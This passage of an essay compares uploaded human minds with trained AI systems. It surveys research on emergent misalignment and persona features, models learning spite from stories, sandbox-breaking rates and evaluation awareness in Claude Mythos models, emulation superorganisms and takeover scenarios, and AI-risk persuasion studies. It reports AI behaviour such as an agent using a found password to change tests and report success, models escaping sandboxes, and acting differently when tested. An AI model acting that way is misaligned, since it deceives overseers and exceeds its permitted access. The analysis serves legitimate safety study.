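
The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected words the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) likewise presents evidence that post-training gives the Assistant a special place in the network's internal representations. Marks and colleagues are unsure how far their theory applies. They point out that networks starting from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go without seeing any human games, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from human characters. AI systems might resemble people less as developers do more post-training, although the three researchers didn't notice this happening during 2025.

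### Learning revenge from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests how easily an assistant picks up human traits. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers had another AI play a user asking for help with everyday problems. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations when this user was rude, and in none when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9 percent of conversations.

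A second experiment used helpers whose body language suggested that they disliked working on spreadsheets, though they never said so and gave good advice. After training on these stories, another model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. The models also absorbed more from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, and more from characters with ties to Yale or Cambridge than from those at less famous universities. The researchers think their results may conflict with the persona selection model, since all the characters were humans rather than AI assistants.

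These results complicate the objection that an AI would have no reason to be vengeful because it lacks the relevant brain circuits. A hundred stories were enough to produce something that works like spite, whatever the underlying mechanism. An upload might well retaliate against an insult too, but it would be unlikely to learn to do so from a few pages of fiction.

### How bad code produced a bad character

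The most striking evidence about trained systems' apparent motives comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which users asked for programming help and received code with security holes they hadn't asked for. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes how the fine-tuned model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48.

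*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. That insecure code was nearly the same as the code that did produce the effect, so the effect seemed to depend on what the code implied about whoever was writing it.

The persona theory explains this as a kind of inference. Each example makes the network more likely to portray the sort of character who would have written it. Suppose the odds are initially a million to one against the Assistant being malicious, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a well-meaning one to add an unrequested security hole. Each example then doubles the odds that the Assistant is malicious, and since $2^{20}$ is about a million, twenty examples would make the odds roughly even. If the user asked for the hole,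 both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds wouldn't change. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows how many pieces of weak evidence could completely change a character.

OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found support for the theory inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The team searched 2.1 million features and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening the most powerful one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the altered models. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature also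 responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Nadaf tested whether the bad character exists before the fine-tuning. Nadaf took an unaltered 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, and extracted the patterns of activity that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking those patterns throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking an equally large random set made no difference. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have worked partly by preventing learning. In separate runs on code, Nadaf couldn't reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the educational version. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the educational version.

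In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where such features come from. Strengthening a single feature in one of Google's Gemma models made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found tales of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI wrote from the same material did. In *Story Imprinting*, an AI also wrote the tales of insulted helpers, and the researchers presented them as the Assistant's replies, which might help explain why the tales had such a strong effect.

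Other work from 2026 suggests that the phenomenon is more complicated than a single evil character emerging. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on bad advice produces harmful recommendations. The results in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) were very sensitive to superficial details, including the length of the answers in the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to cure the problem almost immediately, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths.

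Wang and colleagues also reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment entirely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason for caution about this result. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding task, misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

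An upload given the same 6,000 programming tasks, and so made to write insecure code all day, might become bored or suspicious, and might eventually grow careless about other people's safety. But it would be very unlikely to start praising dictators, because an adult's character doesn't depend on what their latest work implies about them. The misaligned models resemble villains from human fiction, but people don't change in the way these models did. Someone who thinks of a trained system as an upload would probably guess most of the values it shows in ordinary conversation, but badly overestimate how stable those values are.

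### Which goals would it choose?

We might still learn little from an assistant's character about what it would do if left to pick its own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to attempt and then guessed its ingredients in order. Some recipes contained clues to others. The human players earned no extra money for learning recipes, so their choices mostly reflected their own curiosity.

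The people explored gradually and differed a lot from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it, or did surprisingly badly. Different runs of the same model were also much alike, and telling two of the models that they were university students in the experiment helped only a little. These results are direct evidence that the people and the models selected goals differently, and they suggest that a thousand copies of one model may vary much less in their behavior than a thousand people would. However, a potion game can't show whether a system would harm anyone, and all five models are now old.

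### Is alignment a slow way of uploading someone?

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, drew a different lesson from emulation in 2025, arguing that a more intelligent agent can in principle share a less intelligent one's values. Wyeth's example was a faster digital copy of a decent person, which would probably still care about the original. The copy might not care if the original forced it to work without rest, or ran it so fast that it went mad. Wyeth expected to get on well with a copy, and half-seriously practised for this by not squashing bugs.

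The more controversial claim is that there may be no other way. Wyeth thinks a person's values could be almost as complicated as their whole mind, and that many of those values refer to the person who holds them. For example, someone may want to spend centuries proving theorems, which isn't the same as wanting the theorems proved. An AI that learned such values by watching its user would have to predict the user's wishes in stranger and stranger situations. Its model of the user would keep improving until it was, in effect, an emulation, so aligning an AI with someone would amount to uploading them gradually, without a brain scanner.

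This argument requires similar motives, and Wyeth doesn't think ordinary language models have them. One commenter described building approximate copies of people by giving a language model a very long description of them. Wyeth replied that neither this nor fine-tuning was likely to produce a copy that behaved correctly in new situations. Wyeth would instead train a network from scratch to imitate one person, using recordings of that person's brain activity. The recordings would make the person's next action much easier to predict, so training would put less pressure on the network to become an alien actress. Wyeth would supply older and older recordings as training went on, to stop the network from just reading off decisions the person had already made. Another commenter doubted this would work, because getting machine learning to behave well in unfamiliar conditions is notoriously hard.

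Several objections concerned the emulations themselves. One was that a perfect copy of a cruel person would still be a danger to everyone else. Wyeth proposed uploading many people, who could restrain the worst among them. Another was that a copy running much faster than its original might soon have different values. Wyeth replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed, but the commenter who raised this objection thought the reply was mostly a tautology, since people judge the change by their new values. Someone else imagined a company that abandoned human-like minds to build more capable ones, and asked how a company that used only faithful copies could compete.

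The objection most relevant to trained systems is that any powerful AI dealing with people would learn to model them accurately, whether or not it was aligned with them. Wyeth replied that having a model of a person is different from using it to make one's own decisions. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do. So finding human concepts in a language model, even concepts of kindness and guilt, doesn't show how the system will use them.

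## Do emulations pose the same dangers as trained AI systems?

An accurate emulation of a person would share that person's values, rather than merely know what they are. If the person was decent, the emulation would start out decent too. It would still be hard to control if many copies of it ran very fast. But the people who have thought most about how emulations might go wrong worry less about the first copy's character than about how copying would affect a whole population of emulations. Trained systems acquire their faults differently, so a precaution that works for one kind of system may be useless for the other.

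### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition among emulations would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

People spend much of their time tired, distracted or bored, and they can't work while asleep. The owner of an emulation could save its state when it was most alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer job, the owner could have one copy learn the background, save that copy's state, and start a new copy from it for each part of the work.

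Someone who works 40 hours a week at half their best pace does the equivalent of 20 hours at full pace. A computer that ran only fresh copies of that person would work all 168 hours of the week at full pace, more than eight times as much. Shulman estimated more cautiously that output might rise severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

Karnofsky suggested that an owner could train many copies and keep the best one. Deletion would also help this owner, because deleting the rest would free up computers for the next round. But copies who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape, so the owner would need copies who accept deletion.

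Shulman thought the same technology could keep workers loyal. Every copy begins with the motives of the saved state, so the owner can examine that state thoroughly, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Experience might still change a copy's values, so in his proposal the copies agree to be deleted after a limited time. Suppose one copy in 1,000 turns against the group each day. Without replacement, about two thirds would have turned after three years. If the owner replaced them all every night, the disloyal share would never be much above one in 1,000.

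Restarting an emulation from a saved state protects against values that drift, but not against a fault that was already there when the state was saved. If the emulation held a grudge at that point and the tests miss it, every fresh copy will have it.

Shulman pointed out that some people already hold views that would allow them to accept such a life. In a survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who agrees might see deletion and a restart from the previous night as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might believe that deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

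Only a few emulations would need such views at first, because the market would do the rest. Owners would keep making copies while a worker earned more than its hardware cost to rent, and this would drive wages down until they barely covered the rent. A small advantage would then decide who could afford to exist. If a lineage starts with a share $p_0$ of the population and grows by a factor of $1 + a$ relative to everyone else in each round of copying, its share $p_n$ after $n$ rounds satisfies

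$$\frac{p_n}{1 - p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}(1 + a)^n$$

A lineage that starts at 1 percent of the population with a 10 percent advantage in each round grows to half the population after about 48 rounds and to 99 percent after about 96. If each round took a week, reaching 99 percent would take less than two years.

A government could ban the practice, but a country with such a ban might fall behind one without it. Shulman also thought superorganisms would fight differently. He imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, which is a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could replace its lost copies once it had built new hardware, so its members would see the losses as much like the deletions that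 happen every day.

These dangers could arise even if the person scanned was not evil. The members of a superorganism might be brave, generous and devoted to one another and still be very dangerous to everyone outside it.

### Would the copies stay united?

The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* imagines a society of emulations, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that shared values were the best way to get them. He observed that values in both nature and human organisations tend to match closely on a small scale and much less on a large one. For example, the parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family do, and the people in a firm agree more than the people in a nation.

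Hanson thought that Shulman pictured values as a small file that could easily be stored in every part of a large mind. If values are instead mixed in with everything else a mind knows and does, they may change whenever part of the system adapts to local conditions, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Even perfect agreement about values wouldn't guarantee good coordination, since two parents who want the same things for their child can both forget to collect her from school.

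Specialisation is a more concrete difficulty. Suppose one copy spends years learning surgery and another learns tax law. There may be no way to merge them into a single mind with both skills. The owner could keep using one all-rounder, but even the best may be much worse at surgery than the best surgeon.

An owner could respond by keeping a separate saved state for each speciality. With a thousand specialities, the owner would need to test a thousand states for loyalty, however many copies ran from each, and keep the states' values consistent with one another. This would be a real burden, though perhaps not a prohibitive one. Hanson also thought that making emulations more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because human minds have already evolved over a long time to fit loyal teams.

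Hanson instead proposed relying on property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and they managed without sharing one another's values. Before its owner copied it, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and die when it could no longer pay to run. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves against strangers, so extending those rights to their own copies would require little more.

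This society would be harsh, but it wouldn't act as a single agent. Hanson accepted that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, and that organisations might therefore become somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason to expect one organisation to take over the world.

A reader of Hanson's post added that it matters which values the copies share. Having the same values won't make them sacrifice anything if they all believe that the individual comes first, or are all psychopaths. To sacrifice themselves, they need to value the group's orders above their own lives, but they can disagree about almost everything else.

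There are no emulations to observe, and neither an economist's theory nor a biologist's analogy can settle how they would behave. Hanson's objection about specialists is weaker against trained systems than against emulations. Developers routinely start a language model afresh from the same saved network for each conversation, without having to persuade anyone to accept deletion, and OpenAI's agents divided up the Navier–Stokes problem through instructions and messages, with no separate training for each speciality. Shulman's plan for loyalty is also weaker for trained systems, because it relies on starting from motives that somebody understands.

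### Making an emulation cleverer

A faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, so people who wanted a smarter worker would have to change the copy. Shulman expected owners to use software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery and genetic changes. He thought this would mostly produce impaired or mentally ill copies, but occasionally a better one. Owners could delete the failures and build on the successes, which is roughly how evolution works.

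Nobody understands brains well enough to change intelligence without changing other traits. If the owner keeps whichever copies do best on a test of ability, the copies' values can change without anyone noticing. Suppose each round of selection shifts a copy's values by a typical amount $\sigma$ in a random direction. The shifts partly cancel out, so after $n$ rounds the values are typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ from where they started, or $10\sigma$ after 100 rounds. But if the changes that improve scores also tend to push values one way, for example because ruthless copies get more done, those pushes add up without cancelling. An average push of half of $\sigma$ per round would move the values by $50\sigma$ over 100 rounds.

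One writer on LessWrong proposed leaving long gaps between rounds of improvement, so that the improved minds had time to work out how to change themselves without losing their values. Alternatively, the owner could stop once the emulations were slightly cleverer than people and ask them to design a safer AI. Both plans require every owner of emulations to show restraint. Shulman expected the opposite in a fiercely competitive market, where one group's risky change could force its rivals to copy it even if it made insanity or a change of values more likely. After enough of these changes, the population might contain nothing that its human ancestors would have valued.

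The LessWrong writer also noted that the people who are uploaded might not be typical. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain and might not work, so it would attract people who take risks. Any uploads who then agreed to experiment on themselves would have to be willing to create large numbers of broken copies. Both filters might remove cautious people, who would be the most useful to have in charge.

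An emulation that lost some of its human values could cause a different kind of disaster from a machine whose goals have nothing to do with people. The machine might destroy them, while the emulation might build a world that still contained people but was much worse than it could have been. The emulation might also be cruel, since human brains already have that capacity.

Salamon argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, that emulation was not a stable end state. If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence, emulated researchers can design it faster, so a world with emulations will soon have other kinds of AI unless something stops the research. Engineers might also edit the emulations, and edited brains "can become inhuman fast". A clan of copies of a single upload might take over first, through trade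 or hacking.

Salamon nevertheless thought that getting emulations first would probably improve humanity's chances, because we would know relatively well what to expect from them. A country with a four-year lead over its rivals could run emulated researchers 1,000 times faster than humans, giving them 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. This assumes that the researchers would stay sane and careful throughout, and that safety research consists almost entirely of thinking. Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first, since the same research could speed up brain-like AI.

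### Comparing the dangers

An altered emulation starts with human values and then goes through repeated selection for performance. A trained system goes through similar selection but doesn't start from any particular person, so the altered emulation falls somewhere between an unaltered emulation and a trained system.

| | Faithful emulation | Emulation altered to be cleverer | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
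| Where do its goals come from? | The person whose brain engineers scanned | That person, plus side effects of the alterations | Human writing, then the answers and actions that developers reinforced |
| How well can people predict its motives? | Fairly well at first, from the person's history | Less well after each round of changes | Mainly by testing, which may miss what it does in new situations |
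| How much do versions differ? | Fresh copies hardly differ; long-running ones may drift apart | Possibly a great deal | Copies of one version share a network; a new version may behave very differently |
| How could people lose control? | United copies gain power, or one person's ambitions operate on a huge scale | Selection for ability wears away the original values | Training produces a harmful tendency that appears once the system has enough access |
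| Which safeguards follow? | Choose the person carefully, limit copies and speed, restart from tested states, offer fair terms | Test values as well as ability, make changes slowly, agree limits with rivals | Test every version, restrict access, monitor actions, change the training |

The table's first column may overstate how well we can predict behavior. How somebody behaved during 50 years of ordinary life is weak evidence of how they would behave after 500 years in a computer with a thousand copies of themselves. Still, a long record of kindness is much better evidence about a faithful copy than about a trained system that talks like a kind person, because the copy has the brain that produced the record.

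### From 39 percent to 3 percent

One version of a trained AI system can behave very differently from the next. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports recent tests of Anthropic's models in a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. A sandbox is a closed-off environment meant to stop software from affecting anything outside it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent.

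We would not expect anything like this between fresh copies of one person. An employer might leave 1,000 copies of an accountant alone in identical offices, each with an unlocked cabinet that the copies have orders not to open. If 390 of them open it, about 390 of the next 1,000 will too. The number might fall to 31 if the second group had heard that someone was fired for opening it, but their characters would be the same, and the employer would know exactly what had changed.

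Mythos 5.2 isn't a copy of Mythos 5, and copies of either model would presumably behave as consistently as the accountants. It would be fairer to compare Mythos 5.2 with a second scan of the accountant, taken some months later. But few adults would become so much more scrupulous in that time without some powerful experience. Developers can change a model's habits that much by training a new version, and the new version may not remember the change.

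Further training can remove a bad habit from an AI system, while an employer might never cure an uploaded accountant of one, so the instability of trained systems isn't only a reason for alarm. But training can also make behaviour worse. In emergent misalignment, a few thousand examples of insecure code changed a model's behaviour well beyond coding. A good record therefore doesn't pass automatically from one version of a model to the next. A company that has trusted an accountant for ten years has good reason to trust a copy of that accountant, but ten months of good behaviour from one model is weaker evidence about its replacement.

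A model's behaviour is hard to predict, even for its developers. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. That judgement came from a broad automated assessment, so it doesn't contradict the later figure of 39 percent in a weakened sandbox. But someone who knew only the general rating probably wouldn't have predicted that figure.

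The motive may not have been much like a prisoner's, either. Anthropic reported that the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, overstepped in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions, and that it did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. A system that takes a password to finish a job can do serious damage even if it has no wish to be free.

The improvement also may not last outside the laboratory. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discussed signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic's tools linked Mythos 5.2's internal awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in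 which direction. The audits were not the sandbox tests, so they don't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well in the sandbox only because it suspected a test.

An emulation could create the same difficulty. The staged situations that Shulman recommended would work only if the copy believed they were real, and a clever person who had heard of the practice would be suspicious of every apparent chance to escape.

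### A place on the team

One of Critch's commenters had heard policymakers suggest making the AI think like a human or giving it a place on the team. These suggestions show how picturing a human mind in a computer could lead to bad policy. But this is only an anecdote. The commenter didn't say how many policymakers made such suggestions, and the policymakers may not have heard about emulations.

A talented employee who feels shut out may leave or sabotage the work, and will usually behave better if given some respect and a share in the decisions. An upload might respond the same way because it would have the same need to belong, so offering it fair terms could make everyone safer.

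An AI agent that has to make a company's software pass a set of tests before morning might find a colleague's password in a shared folder, use it to change the tests, and report success. Inviting the agent to meetings wouldn't help, because it isn't acting out of resentment at being left out. Giving it a team account would make matters worse by letting it find more passwords. The company would do better to restrict what the agent can access, log its actions, have someone else check the tests, and report the incident to the developer, who can change the agent's training.

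Politeness might still matter for some models, like the one in *Story Imprinting* that gave harmful advice only to rude users. Treating an AI as a colleague could therefore improve its behaviour if training had taught it to act like a human who takes offence. But a company would have to test the model to find out, and a safety plan that depended on every user being polite would be unreliable.

The advice to make the AI think like a human is harder to assess because it could mean several things. If the policymakers meant that an AI should have human social instincts, Herd and Byrnes would agree that this could help, but nobody knows how to build those instincts. If the policymakers meant human motives in general, the AI would have ambition and spite as well as sympathy.

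Someone who thinks of every AI as a trained system might make the opposite mistake and expect to fix a rebellious upload by adjusting its responses until it stopped complaining. This might only teach a frightened person to keep quiet.

### The emulation as a victim

Confining an emulation might protect people from it, but it might also wrong the emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making an AI safe may conflict with treating it well, and illustrate this with an emulation called Emma.

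In their story, governments banned AI models above a certain level after a series of disasters in the 2030s. By 2080, a company called OpenMind has turned to brain emulation instead. It builds Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers and sets many of her parameters to the average across their brains. She needs the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error before she can think coherently, and for part of that time her mind resembles a dream or a psychosis.

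OpenMind then works on Emma's goals. It tricks her into believing she has escaped and offers her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It makes her feel fear or stress when she has forbidden thoughts, until she stops having them. For office work, it restarts her in a state where she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday. By the time she goes on general sale, Emma and her copies have lived through more than 10 billion subjective years.

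Bradley and Saad count ten ways this plausibly wrongs her. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, destroys earlier versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It also exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political say. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such a mind until somebody has dealt with these problems. They don't claim that it's impossible to align one ethically, and they don't want companies to release one unaligned.

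Giving Emma a lot of pleasure wouldn't excuse OpenMind for harming her, just as stealing $1,000 from a colleague is wrong even if you once helped her get a pay rise worth more than that. The company might also argue that a less scrupulous rival will build emulations if it doesn't. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, their reasoning creates the race they fear. Making Emma happy with her work doesn't help much either, because her contentment would come from brainwashing, which she couldn't have agreed to beforehand.

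This last point depends on how OpenMind made Emma. She is a blend of many people, which the company then trained, so in some ways she resembles a trained system more than an upload. A faithful copy of one volunteer would remember agreeing to the terms before the scan, as in Hanson's contracts. We might still doubt that a person can sign away the rights of a copy who has to live with the consequences, but at least somebody with the copy's values would have consented.

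A faithful copy wouldn't escape the conflict, though. Shulman's methods for keeping emulations loyal include staged situations, inspection of their minds and regular deletion, all of which correspond to items on Bradley and Saad's list. Shulman would answer that members of a superorganism accept this treatment willingly. But he also expected owners to strengthen that willingness by experimenting on copies, which raises the same doubt about whether the emulations' consent is genuine.

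Sympathy for the upload can distract listeners when a speaker only wants to explain AI risk. Someone who has just imagined being shut in a box for a century may decide that the upload has every right to break out and should be released. That could well be the right response to an innocent human prisoner, but it has no bearing on whether a trained system with dangerous tendencies should have access to the internet.

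Bradley and Saad extend their argument to trained systems through Antony, an imaginary AI from 2030. He has a body, several senses and a constantly updated internal picture of the world, and he keeps learning after his release. They argue that he would deserve moral consideration because there is a reasonable chance that he is conscious, and he might have interests that matter even if he isn't. They think even a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests like a human's would be enough to require a justification for her treatment. At those odds, 10 billion years of experience would carry the same expected weight as 100 million years that were certain to matter.

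The case for Antony, the trained system, is weaker than the case for Emma, the upload, because it relies on disputed theories of consciousness instead of a close resemblance to a human brain. Using an upload as the example therefore makes it seem more certain than it is that a trained system can be a victim. It may also mislead us about how a trained system could be harmed. Bradley and Saad describe a trade-off in which a more human-like AI is more likely to suffer in ways we recognise, while a stranger one might suffer in ways we can't imagine.

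That trade-off gives policymakers another reason to be careful about asking engineers to make AI think like a human. If engineers succeeded, the usual safety measures such as deceptive tests and memory erasure would be much harder to justify.

### Dangers from the people in charge

Emulations and trained systems pose many of the same dangers. Both could outnumber and outpace their human supervisors, and both could have practical reasons to collect resources and avoid being switched off. Their developers would be equally tempted to skip a test when a rival was catching up. A fault in the saved original would also appear in every copy, whereas a human organisation usually has some members who would object.

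Some of the most serious shared dangers can arise even when the AI obeys. Shulman pointed out that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one trusted emulation, replacing each copy after a short shift so that its loyalty wouldn't change. It could also assign a copy to watch each resident. A good government might use this power to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or to protect a democratic constitution, but a bad one could make itself permanent, because its soldiers would never refuse an order and its officials would never leak a document.

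Shulman was hopeful that the same method might make practical some treaties that are impossible to verify today. Two countries that distrusted each other could exchange teams of inspectors, with copies loyal to each side on every team, and regularly return the inspectors to their saved states so that they couldn't carry secrets home.

A government could do all of this with trained systems if it could make them reliable enough. It wouldn't matter to the residents whether the mind watching them had once been a person or had learned from text. Better techniques for making an AI loyal would reduce the danger of rebellion but increase the danger from whoever gives the orders. Bradley and Saad's story includes this second danger too, since OpenMind prepares special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes once she has passed her safety tests.

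## What do experiments show about persuading people of AI risk?

A speaker who compares AI to an upload presumably wants listeners to end up both worried and better informed. Critch's informal trial of the slow-motion video and one commenter's account of policymakers' replies are only anecdotal evidence about whether such comparisons work. Researchers have also run surveys and experiments on arguments about AI risk, but most of these measured how worried people became, and few tested whether people understood what could go wrong.

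### How far do arguments move people?

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 people to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, discussed whether we live in a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that average concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and that roughly two thirds of the effect remained a month later. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group, but the differences among the four essays could easily have been due to chance.

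Half a point is probably a small effect. If answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, for example, it would be 0.2 standard deviations. The participants were also unusual, because Alexander recruited them on his own blog with a post called *AI Persuasion Experiment*. About 98 percent had already heard of the debate over AI risk. One commenter suspected that some participants had raised their answers out of politeness to a writer they liked.

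Alexander's more specific questions show where these readers had doubts. Before reading, they rated the likelihood that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity at 6.8 out of 10 on average, but gave only 5.7 to human-level AI arriving before 2100 and 4.8 to such an AI becoming superintelligent within a year. Arguing from an upload wouldn't have helped much to persuade them of the last two, which are about timing.

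Katja Grace, who wrote out the basic argument for AI risk, ran a less formal survey with Nathan Young in 2024. They polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something close to it, read one short argument, and estimated again. The first estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent.

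In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve left them unchanged. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20 percent of people raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, for an average increase of about 1.3 percentage points. Grace and Young concluded that the counterarguments had probably caused people to lower their estimates in the first round. That seems likely, although the rounds involved different people and the first was very small.

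The answer format also affected people's estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions than people who typed a number or pressed a button, perhaps because it's hard to put a slider back exactly where it was. Those who chose from buttons showing ranges gave lower initial estimates. Young suggested that buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. Researchers could easily mistake such effects for a change of 1.3 points.

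Grace and Young also included a control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They may have rated it highly because they agreed that AI will make a lot of music. A high rating for an argument is therefore poor evidence that it has changed anyone's mind about AI risk.

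### Other species and a rich eight-year-old

The other ten arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. None of them uses an upload, but one compares AI to a second species. On this argument, humans dominate other animals mainly because we think and coordinate better, so an AI that did both better than us would dominate us. The list gives three replies. Human dominance may depend on accumulated culture more than on individual intelligence. Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them. And powerful countries often control weaker ones without wiping them out.

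This argument did fairly well in the poll, but three others raised people's estimates more. They concerned powerful people using AI to impose their own values, AI helping to create other dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. As one commenter pointed out, it cited typical expert estimates of 0.4 to 5 percent, which gave anyone with a higher estimate a reason to lower it. The exact ranking is unreliable because there were only about 45 people per argument.

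Noah Wilson tested a scenario closer to an upload in a pilot study of 100 people, 20 of them friends and family. Each participant read one of four short texts. In one, adapted from Ajeya Cotra, the reader imagines being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some will say whatever pleases the child, and others are hiding plans of their own. The child can judge them only by their behavior in interviews.

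Thirteen of the 25 people who read this story said they became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Across all four texts, 79 percent of readers reported at least some increase. But Wilson had no group that read something unrelated, and asked people how much their views had changed instead of measuring their views before and after. People who read about AI disasters and are then asked whether the text made them more concerned can easily guess the expected answer.

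Wilson reported an effect size of 0.228 for concern and interpreted it as a moderate shift, but that statistic (Cohen's *f*) measures how much the four texts differed from one another. Those differences weren't statistically significant, so the pilot can't show that the child's story works better or worse than an explanation of instrumental convergence, one of the other texts.

The story explains more than an upload does because it includes a parallel to training, which a story about an upload leaves out. Developers select an AI by its visible behaviour without knowing what produced it, much as the child must choose an applicant. The applicants are still human, however, and a dishonest one is easy to picture as a greedy executive.

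### Does it matter whether AI sounds human?

A larger experiment varied only how human the AI sounded. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans to read about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts used human-like wording. For example, they said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other texts said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind" the models. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and 718 of them passed a comprehension test on the texts.

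The wording made little difference. The team used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. With about 360 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though this might be partly because the questions about it differed before and after. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, which is the belief an upload story is meant to affect.

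The warnings may also have led people to describe AI in more human terms. Participants who read the warnings used more human-like language afterward when they wrote about a conversation between a person and a chatbot. This evidence is weak by the usual standards, with a Bayes factor of about 2.7.

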